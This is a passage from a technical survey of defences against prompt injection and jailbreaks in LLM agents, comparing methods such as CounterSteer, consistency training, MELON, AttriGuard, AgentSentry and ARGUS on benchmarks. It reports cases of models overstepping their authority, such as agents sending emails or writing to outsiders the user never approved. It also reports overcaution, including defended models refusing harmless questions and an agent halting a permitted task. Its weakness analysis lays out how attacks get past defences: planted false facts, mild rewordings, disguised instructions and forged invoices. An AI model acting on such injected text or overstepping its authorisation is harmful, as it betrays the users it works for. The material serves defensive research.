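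The adaptive test used AutoDojo, a program that rewrites each attack over six rounds based on how the defended agent responds. On gpt-oss-20b, these attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time without a defence and 17.5% with CounterSteer. The success rate fell from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but CounterSteer helped little on Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. For gpt-oss-20b, the defence was weakest in the banking setting, where 45.8% of attacks still succeeded. The successful attack there was a false item on a bill, which contains no instruction for CounterSteer to weaken.

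Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact direction and strength. Suffixes optimised with this knowledge succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, so the defence doesn't rely on keeping the direction secret, at least against attacks of this form.

A simple search over wordings exposed a larger weakness. The attacker tried 24 wordings for each of 18 cases and triggered a planted tool call in 3 cases, but changed an argument of a legitimate call, such as the recipient, in 13. Mild wordings were among the most effective, probably because the defence was fitted mainly on instructions that claim authority.

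The timing of the decision also matters. When gpt-oss-20b adopted a false argument, it usually quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning first. Probes on the planted text barely predicted whether it would adopt the argument (AUROC 0.53), while probes at the point where it wrote the argument reached 0.82 to 0.90. By then the attacker's claim is in the model's own words, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. When Russinovich also steered the model while it wrote, the attacker still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases.

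SecAlign retrains the model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to planted instructions. The same search succeeded against it in 1 of 18 cases. SecAlign's training included the same types of wording, so the comparison favours it.

### Consistency training

Consistency training also changes the model itself. The developer pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a jailbreak or a leading remark, then trains the model to respond to the wrapped version as it does to the clean prompt. For sycophancy, this removes the need to reword each question neutrally at run time.

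Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the original model answers the clean prompt, giving a response *y*. Training then minimises

−log *p*θ(*y* | wrapped prompt),

where θ stands for the weights being trained. If the model initially gives *y* a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and at a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.1.

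Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches activations instead of words. It minimises the average of

|*h*θ(wrapped prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)|²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Here *h*₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. Before training anything, they tested the idea by copying activations from clean prompts into runs on wrapped ones. This raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B resisted a wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%.

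Neither version needs anyone to write ideal answers, but both assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one. This left about 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | No training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
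| Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless questions answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless questions answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong suggestions resisted | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks but also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak questions, which resemble jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce these refusals. The two versions did about equally well against sycophancy, though Gemini had little room to improve. Gemma 3 27B resisted 67.8% of wrong suggestions before this training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT.

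In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacking model against each defended model to generate adaptive attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against static injections, with 4.4% succeeding on one benchmark compared with 29.6% for ACT, but ACT did better against adaptive injections, with 37.0% succeeding compared with 57.4% for BCT. ACT also did better on three of the other four models, but neither version was robust on Gemma-4-E4B.

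Shah and colleagues found that ACT's effect on jailbreaks resembles steering. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations to get a direction. Adding this direction to the original Qwen3-8B's activations made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained version's activations made that version comply again. ACT therefore seems to build into the weights something close to the fixed correction that CounterSteer applies from outside.

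### Training agents without teaching them to ignore tools

Agents need training pairs that also include legitimate instructions. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a password change that requires a verification code. The original model fetched the code with its tools and finished the task. A model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task on its own.

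In RAISED, the model writes its own practice tasks, many of which require it to act on legitimate guidance in a tool output. It solves them and then, in a separate call, writes injections for the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. Training compares probabilities for every possible next token, not just the words of one answer. If *q*ᵢ is the original model's distribution at token *i* with the clean history, and *h*ᵢ′ is either that history or its attacked version, training minimises

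Σ *D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*θ(· | *h*ᵢ′)), summed over the tokens *i* that the model wrote,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Including clean histories keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for Gemma-4-12B. SecAlign++ is a later version of SecAlign.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
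| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

The difference was larger on AgentDyn, where outside text often contains instructions the task needs. The original model completed 61.7% of unattacked tasks, RAISED 60.0% and SecAlign++ 45.6%. All the attacks were static, so these results don't show whether RAISED would withstand a search like the one Shah and colleagues used.

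### Coverage and access

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how well consistency training generalizes beyond its training pairs. They used four methods, including BCT and ACT, to train two models to ignore a suggested answer placed before a multiple-choice question. All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions in that position. But they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much, because a model that ignores every suggestion satisfies the training objective perfectly.

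The position of the suggestion also mattered. When it came at the very end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Rate matching on Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive to position. Rate matching, the subject of *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards the model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion. An attacker who knows which positions and wordings the training covered can try others, and the developer can respond only by preparing more pairs and training again.

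Consistency training also copies any bad behaviour that a model shows on clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Gupta and colleagues report that it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, and that the increase was significant for ACT.

Many users of commercial models also lack the access these methods need: probes and CounterSteer require the model's activations, and consistency training requires changing its weights. A company that only sends prompts to another company's model can use an outside sanitizer or a comparison run, but must rely on the provider for these three methods. The provider must repeat the preparation for each new model. For CounterSteer, collecting the activations and fitting the direction took roughly one to two hours on a single GPU node, and testing the result took most of the computing time. CounterSteer must also know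 where each tool output begins and ends, so it doesn't protect against a poisoned web page that the user pastes into the request.

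## How the methods compare and where attackers can exploit them

Every defence in the table alters something, keeps the rest, and relies on an assumption about how attacks work, which is listed in the last column. An attacker who knows which defence is running will look for text that violates that assumption.

| Method | Altered | Kept | Compared | What raises an alarm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
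| Paraphrase | Wording of the whole prompt | Meaning | Nothing | Nothing; the model answers the paraphrase | The attack needs its exact wording, and the model refuses the plain request |
| Backtranslation | Whole prompt, replaced by a request inferred from the answer | Intent | Whether the model refuses | A refusal of the inferred request | The answer reveals the request but not its disguise |
| SmoothLLM | Random characters | Most of the text | Answers to several copies | A majority of safe answers | The attack is more fragile than the request |
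| Erase-and-check | Tokens, by deletion | The remainder | A filter's verdicts | Any flagged remainder | The attack is a short addition to a request the filter recognises |
| ONION | One word at a time | The other words | Perplexity | A large fall in perplexity | The trigger is an improbable word |
| Contrastive decoding | Leading wording | The question | Token scores | Nothing; the scores change | Rewording removes only bias |
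| PromptArmor | Text a model identifies as injected | The rest of the tool output | Nothing | A suspected instruction | The model recognises planted instructions |
| CausalArmor | The user's request or one tool output | Everything else | Probability of the action | A tool output matters more than the request | The attack's influence is measurable, and cleaning removes it |
| MELON | The user's request | Tool outputs | Tool calls | The same call in both runs | Planted text works whatever the request |
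| AttriGuard | Language of tool outputs | The request and past actions | Tool calls | A call missing from the comparison run | Rewording weakens commands but not facts |
| AgentSentry | The request, the outside text, or both | The saved state | Actions in up to four runs | Suspected instructions drive a risky action | The attack is an instruction the defence can find |
| CounterSteer | Activations over tool outputs | The text | Nothing during use | Nothing | Successful attacks share a direction |
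| Consistency training | The model's weights | The prompt | Paired prompts, during training | Nothing | New attacks resemble the training pairs |

### Developers' results and a rival's retest

Most published attack success rates come from each defence's own developers, who used different models and test cases. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AgentSentry, tested several rival defences on the same 949 static AgentDojo attacks, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. The table gives the range across the three models, and its last column compares each defence with the undefended agent.

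| Defence | Attack success, developers' tests | Attack success, retest | Utility under attack, retest | False positive rate, retest | Change in benign utility, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.2–38.9% | 40.2–57.7% | 0% | – |
| MELON | 0.2–1.3% | 1.0–1.9% | 27.8–41.1% | 14.4–23.7% | −21.6 to −4.1 points |
| CausalArmor | 0.1–0.5% | 12.0–13.0% | 48.1–55.9% | 45.4–66.0% | −16.5 to −4.1 points |
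| AttriGuard | 0% | 1.5–7.3% | 67.7–74.9% | 20.6–25.8% | −9.3 to −1.0 points |
| AgentSentry | 0% | Same test | 71.7–82.5% | 2.1–5.2% | −5.2 to +3.1 points |

A false positive does more harm with some defences than with others. On GPT-4o, MELON intervened in 23 of the 97 harmless tasks, and the agent completed 21 fewer than without a defence. CausalArmor intervened in 56, but the agent completed only 7 fewer. MELON ends the task after an alarm, whereas CausalArmor cleans a document and lets the agent continue. Most of CausalArmor's false positives therefore did not stop the agent from completing the task.

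Attacks still rarely succeeded against MELON in the retest. AttriGuard and CausalArmor did worse than in their developers' tests, but the retest used none of the models on which their developers had reported results. The test cases also differed, since He and colleagues' evaluation of AttriGuard had left out attacks that only change the agent's text and tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow outside instructions. Zhang and colleagues' percentages work out to 34 successful attacks against AttriGuard on GPT-4o, 12 on GPT-3.5-turbo and 55 on Qwen3-Max. Cases like the excluded ones could account for many of these failures, but probably not all. For example, one attacker's goal in the travel setting is to have the agent recommend a certain hotel, which takes no tool call. AgentDojo pairs that goal with all 20 travel tasks, so it could account for at most 20 of AttriGuard's 23 failures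 in that setting on Qwen3-Max.

The 4 of 96 user tasks that He and colleagues removed are too few to explain AttriGuard's false alarms in the retest, where it intervened in 20 to 25 of 97 harmless tasks.

The reason CausalArmor did so much worse is less clear. Ahad and colleagues found no released code for the part they wanted to study, so they rebuilt it from the published description. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, their version may differ from the original in its proxy model or its sanitizer, and both components affect the results.

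Results can differ between studies even when the model is the same. On Llama-3.3-70B, MELON's developers reported an average attack success rate of 1.27%, while He and colleagues measured 10.46%, even though the undefended agent was less vulnerable in their test (15.48% compared with 28.50%). They noticed that this model often makes small syntax errors in its tool calls, such as a missing bracket. If the comparison run makes such an error, MELON finds no matching call and lets the original one through. This may explain part of the difference, though nobody tested it.

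Developers know how to configure their own defence and have less reason to tune a competitor's, so a rival's retest can underestimate a defence even when done in good faith. Rankings also depend on the attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' separate test of 96 attacks spread over many steps, 37 succeeded against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard, reversing their order in the main test. MELON let through fewer than either, 32, but only because it withheld the email the user had asked the agent to send, so the agent completed none of the tasks.

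The retest is therefore good evidence that a near-zero attack success rate may not carry over to other models and cases, but weaker evidence about which defence is best. The finding that MELON lowers utility under attack is better supported, because He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and MELON's own developers all observed it on every model they tried.

### Harmful content that survives cleaning

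Cleaning fails if it leaves the harmful part in place. Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM can leave fluent jailbreaks intact, and ONION can miss triggers that contain no odd word. PromptArmor, CausalArmor and AgentSentry are vulnerable when a planted request doesn't look like one. In an example from He et al., an attack got past PromptArmor by presenting the theft of private messages as a routine company procedure. Mathematical guarantees help only within their limits. For example, the guarantee for erase-and-check covers added text only up to a fixed length.

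Removing more text makes such failures rarer. When Zhang and colleagues halved the length of each passage that AgentSentry cuts, the number of adapted attacks that succeeded rose from 2 of 19 to 6 of 19. Another version of AgentSentry cleaned the text whenever its probe found a suspected instruction, whether or not the instruction was affecting the user's task. It stopped about as many attacks as the normal version but intervened in 21 of 36 harmless tasks, compared with 6 of 36 for the normal version.

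A separate check on the proposed action can catch some of what the cleaning misses. AgentSentry includes one, but its developers' tests don't isolate how much the check contributes.

### Planted text that acts differently in the two runs

MELON is the most exposed to this weakness, and adaptive attackers beat it in most cases. CausalArmor may have a related weakness because it measures influence with a smaller proxy model. Text that sways the agent's model but not the proxy would appear to have no effect. This weakness in CausalArmor is inferred from its design, not measured.

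Disguising an attack to evade a comparison run can also weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks designed to evade AgentSentry's probe. Three of them failed even on the undefended agent, because the disguise had made the instruction less forceful. AgentSentry blocked all the attacks that still worked on the undefended agent.

One countermeasure is to allow a call only if it also appears in the comparison run, as AttriGuard does. Another is for MELON to use several unrelated requests, chosen at random for each check. Attackers should find it harder to write text that has no effect under any of them but still works under the user's request. However, the MELON paper reports testing replacement tasks only one at a time.

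### A sanitizer or judge that the attacker influences

Paraphrasing, PromptArmor and the sanitizers in CausalArmor and AttriGuard all rely on a second language model that reads the attacker's text. In backtranslation, the second model reads an answer that the attacker has influenced.

The evidence on how easily attackers can hijack these models is mixed. The paraphrasing model in Datta and colleagues' tests usually carried out the planted task, whereas every attempt to instruct AttriGuard's rewriting model failed. Kim and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to CausalArmor's sanitizer. An attacker who hijacked the sanitizer would probably succeed, because CausalArmor executes the agent's next proposal without checking it again.

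The second model should have no tools, a narrow task and as little of the attacker's text as possible. AttriGuard's judge, for example, never receives the tool outputs. It also helps if a program makes the edits, as in AgentSentry, where the language model only marks suspect passages and a program cuts them from the original text. A manipulated model could still leave an attack in place or have a useful passage cut, but it couldn't add a false sentence.

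### An aim that resembles the user's task

He et al. distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from those that only change how the agent uses a tool it already needs. A bank transfer stands out when the user asked for a summary, but a change to the contents of an email the user asked to send is much harder to notice. Limiting the agent to the tools its task requires does not prevent the second kind of attack.

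Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry against 96 long-horizon attacks. Half of them used planted text to try to make the agent collect information that didn't belong in the user's email and include it, while still sending the email to the right person. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry. Without the part that tracks trends over several steps, 43 succeeded. The other 48 attacks tried to change the recipient, and tracking trends made almost no difference to how many of those succeeded. AttriGuard has a similar weakness when an attacker wants the agent to visit a website that the agent already has good reason to visit for the task.

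The natural countermeasure is to restrict both the choice of tool and the information that goes into a call. For example, a rule could let an email to a customer draw only on that customer's file. A developer would have to write such rules for each kind of task, and the rules would sometimes block a legitimate exception.

### Harmless work that triggers alarms and extra cost

An attacker may be satisfied with stopping the user's work. In the retest on GPT-4o, the agent with MELON completed 56.7% of tasks without an attack and 30.3% under attack, although attackers achieved fewer than 1% of their goals. Anyone who could plant an instruction could therefore prevent many tasks by having MELON detect it. AgentSentry reduces this problem by repairing the text and continuing the task.

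False alarms also happen without an attacker, because legitimate actions often depend on outside text. Ahad and colleagues tested this on 24 pairs of cases. In one pair, the user authorises the same transfer to Alice, but types her account number in one case and lets a banking tool look it up in the other. They scored the action with their reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, which compares the influence of the user's request with that of outside text. Using the tool made the authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with either Llama-3.3-70B or Gemma 3 12B as the scoring model.

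Unauthorised actions scored worse on average than authorised ones, so the measure contains some useful information. But moving the value from the user to the tool changed the score more, on average, than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. At thresholds that flagged no authorised action, the measure caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. This fits CausalArmor's many false alarms in the retest.

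Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, in which a language model applies written rules to the most influential passages. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged every action, authorised or not. An outsider might therefore block a legitimate action by contradicting the user, although the test didn't measure whether the user's task failed after a flag.

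Comparison runs also let an attacker slow the agent down and increase its token use. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry used 2.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and took 2.2 times as long. Many long documents would multiply that extra work. None of these tests measured such an attack, but ordinary limits on the length and number of documents should contain it. Asking the user about a flagged action, instead of ending the task, would reduce the harm from false alarms if the questions are rare enough that the user still reads them.

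### False facts instead of instructions

PromptArmor, AttriGuard, AgentSentry and CounterSteer are all designed to detect or weaken commands, so a false statement that contains no command can get through. Adaptive tests of AgentSentry and CounterSteer confirmed this. MELON is also exposed, as in the example of the invoice with a changed account number, but that example was reasoned through rather than measured.

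Rewriting can't fix a statement whose only fault is that it is untrue. The defence has to check the statement against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a supplier's existing record.

### The contextual-integrity argument

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if that statement is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false.

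Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. Those norms cover five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and under what condition it may flow, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five to an agent's actions, where the condition becomes what the user has authorised. On this view, a typical injection misrepresents one of the five, for example by misstating who sent a request or claiming permission that nobody gave.

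One test of current defences used 4,200 specially written pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, where one claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two injection detectors barely distinguished the two versions, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

The agent also did badly when the user had asked only for a summary. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. A version trained with SecAlign to resist injections replied to 88.2% and 85.1% of them, respectively. The false claim raised these rates by only three or four percentage points, so the main failure was that both models sent replies the user hadn't asked for.

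An attacking model made its emails more persuasive by revising them against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 45 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. This raised the success rate from below 1% to 96.7%. Without further changes, the best emails also succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

These experiments show that models judge permission poorly, but they don't show that the problem is unsolvable. In all of them, the right answer depended only on the user's request. A program that blocked outgoing email unless the user had authorised it would have stopped all of these attacks.

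The impossibility argument concerns harder cases, in which the right action depends on a claim that the agent can't verify. Suppose that everything the agent observes, *o*, is the same whether the department head approved the refund or an attacker invented the approval. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays after observing *o*. Because the agent can't tell the two situations apart, *p* is the same in both. The probabilities of the two mistakes are then

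P(pays when the approval is false) + P(refuses when the approval is true) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

If the agent pays 30% of the time, it makes the first mistake with probability 30% and the second with probability 70%. No policy can bring both probabilities below 50%. Adding comparison runs doesn't change this limit, because they only reprocess what the agent has already observed.

The theorem applies only if such a pair of situations exists, and it doesn't prove that every deployment contains one. A reliable way to verify the approval would remove the problem for this pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy. That is a plausible forecast about how people will deploy agents, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

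### ARGUS and tasks that depend on outside text

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the agent has to use outside text to decide what to do. If a user says "pay my latest electricity bill", only the bill gives the amount and the account. The paper's benchmark, AgentLure, has 40 such tasks, each with eight kinds of attack, for 320 cases. The attacks are designed to fit the task. For example, a note planted on a bill might add a service charge payable to someone else, so that the theft uses the same tool as the legitimate payment.

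Their defence, also called ARGUS, checks the reasons for an action in five steps:

1. A language model extracts three limits on the task from the user's request. These leave missing details open but fix what kind of task it is.
2. A program records which texts led to which actions, and which actions brought in new texts.
3. A language model divides each new text into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. An uncertain passage counts as benign only if earlier benign text supports it.
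4. Before an action that changes something, such as a payment, a language model traces each argument to the passages that support it.
5. If an argument relies on an anomalous passage, another check asks whether the benign passages would support it alone. A final check compares the whole action with the limits from step 1. If the action fails, ARGUS blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

In the table, GPT-4o-mini is both the agent and the defence's own model. Tool Filter uses the user's request to choose which tools to permit, and DRIFT also plans the expected tool calls and their arguments.

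| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Tool Filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

MELON stopped slightly more attacks than ARGUS, but the agent completed fewer unattacked tasks with it. Of the 40 unattacked tasks, the agent completed 26 with MELON, 35 with ARGUS and 37 with no defence. MELON's false alarms on documents that contain instructions, such as bills, probably explain much of the gap.

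ARGUS was less successful at helping the agent complete its tasks under attack. The agent completed about a third of them, slightly fewer than without a defence, so stopping the harmful action evidently didn't mean that the agent went on to complete the right one.

Weng and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and a record of why it had blocked each attack. Attack success rose only to 5.9%. This test was milder than the automated search that He and colleagues used against AttriGuard, because the benchmark's builders rewrote each attack and the researchers then tested the final version once. Success rose most for messages passed from one agent to another, from 1 of 40 attacks to 6 of 40. Such messages normally contain claims about what somebody wants or has authorised, so a false claim looks ordinary.

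One of the successful attacks used a forged invoice. The attacker's account was the only one in the evidence, so the payment followed correctly from the text and stayed within the user's request. Weng and colleagues conclude that an agent also needs to authenticate its sources, for example with signed records or checks against other documents.

### Does a unique clean prompt exist?

When the right action depends on outside text, the received text may not determine a single clean prompt. Suppose an email *x* contains a sentence approving a refund. The clean prompt is *x* itself if the sentence is genuine, and *x* without that sentence if an attacker planted it. A deterministic sanitizer that sees only *x* produces the same *S*(*x*) in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A random sanitizer could vary its output but still couldn't tell which version was right. This argument applies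 Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's reasoning to the cleaning step, which they don't discuss.

A tampered invoice is worse because, if the attacker has replaced the account number, the original is no longer in *x*. Even a sanitizer that detected the tampering could only delete the false number.

A defence needs the exact clean prompt only when the plausible clean versions would lead to different actions. If the user wants a summary of an emailed invoice, no plausible clean version of the email justifies transferring money, so any of them gives the right decision. But if the user tells the agent to do whatever Alice asks in her email, removing every request leaves the agent with nothing to do, and keeping them all lets in anything an attacker has added.

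Provenance checks and limits on permitted actions can avoid the reconstruction problem. A program can block payments to any account that isn't in the company's supplier records, without deciding which sentences in an email are genuine. ARGUS is only a partial example because it divides text into benign and anomalous passages, which resembles cleaning. When Weng and colleagues removed that step, attack success rose from 3.8% to 25.0%.

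Clear limits also help models that make their own decisions. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague's message combined an authorised internal task with a request to write to an outsider without the user's approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. A program could enforce the same limit on the email tool without relying on the model to follow it.

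The theorem still applies to these rules. The supplier rule also blocks the first payment to an honest new supplier, because the agent has no evidence that distinguishes this supplier from a thief. The rule lets the company decide in advance which mistake it prefers. To reduce both mistakes, the company has to give the agent new evidence, for example by calling the supplier on a number it had before the invoice arrived.
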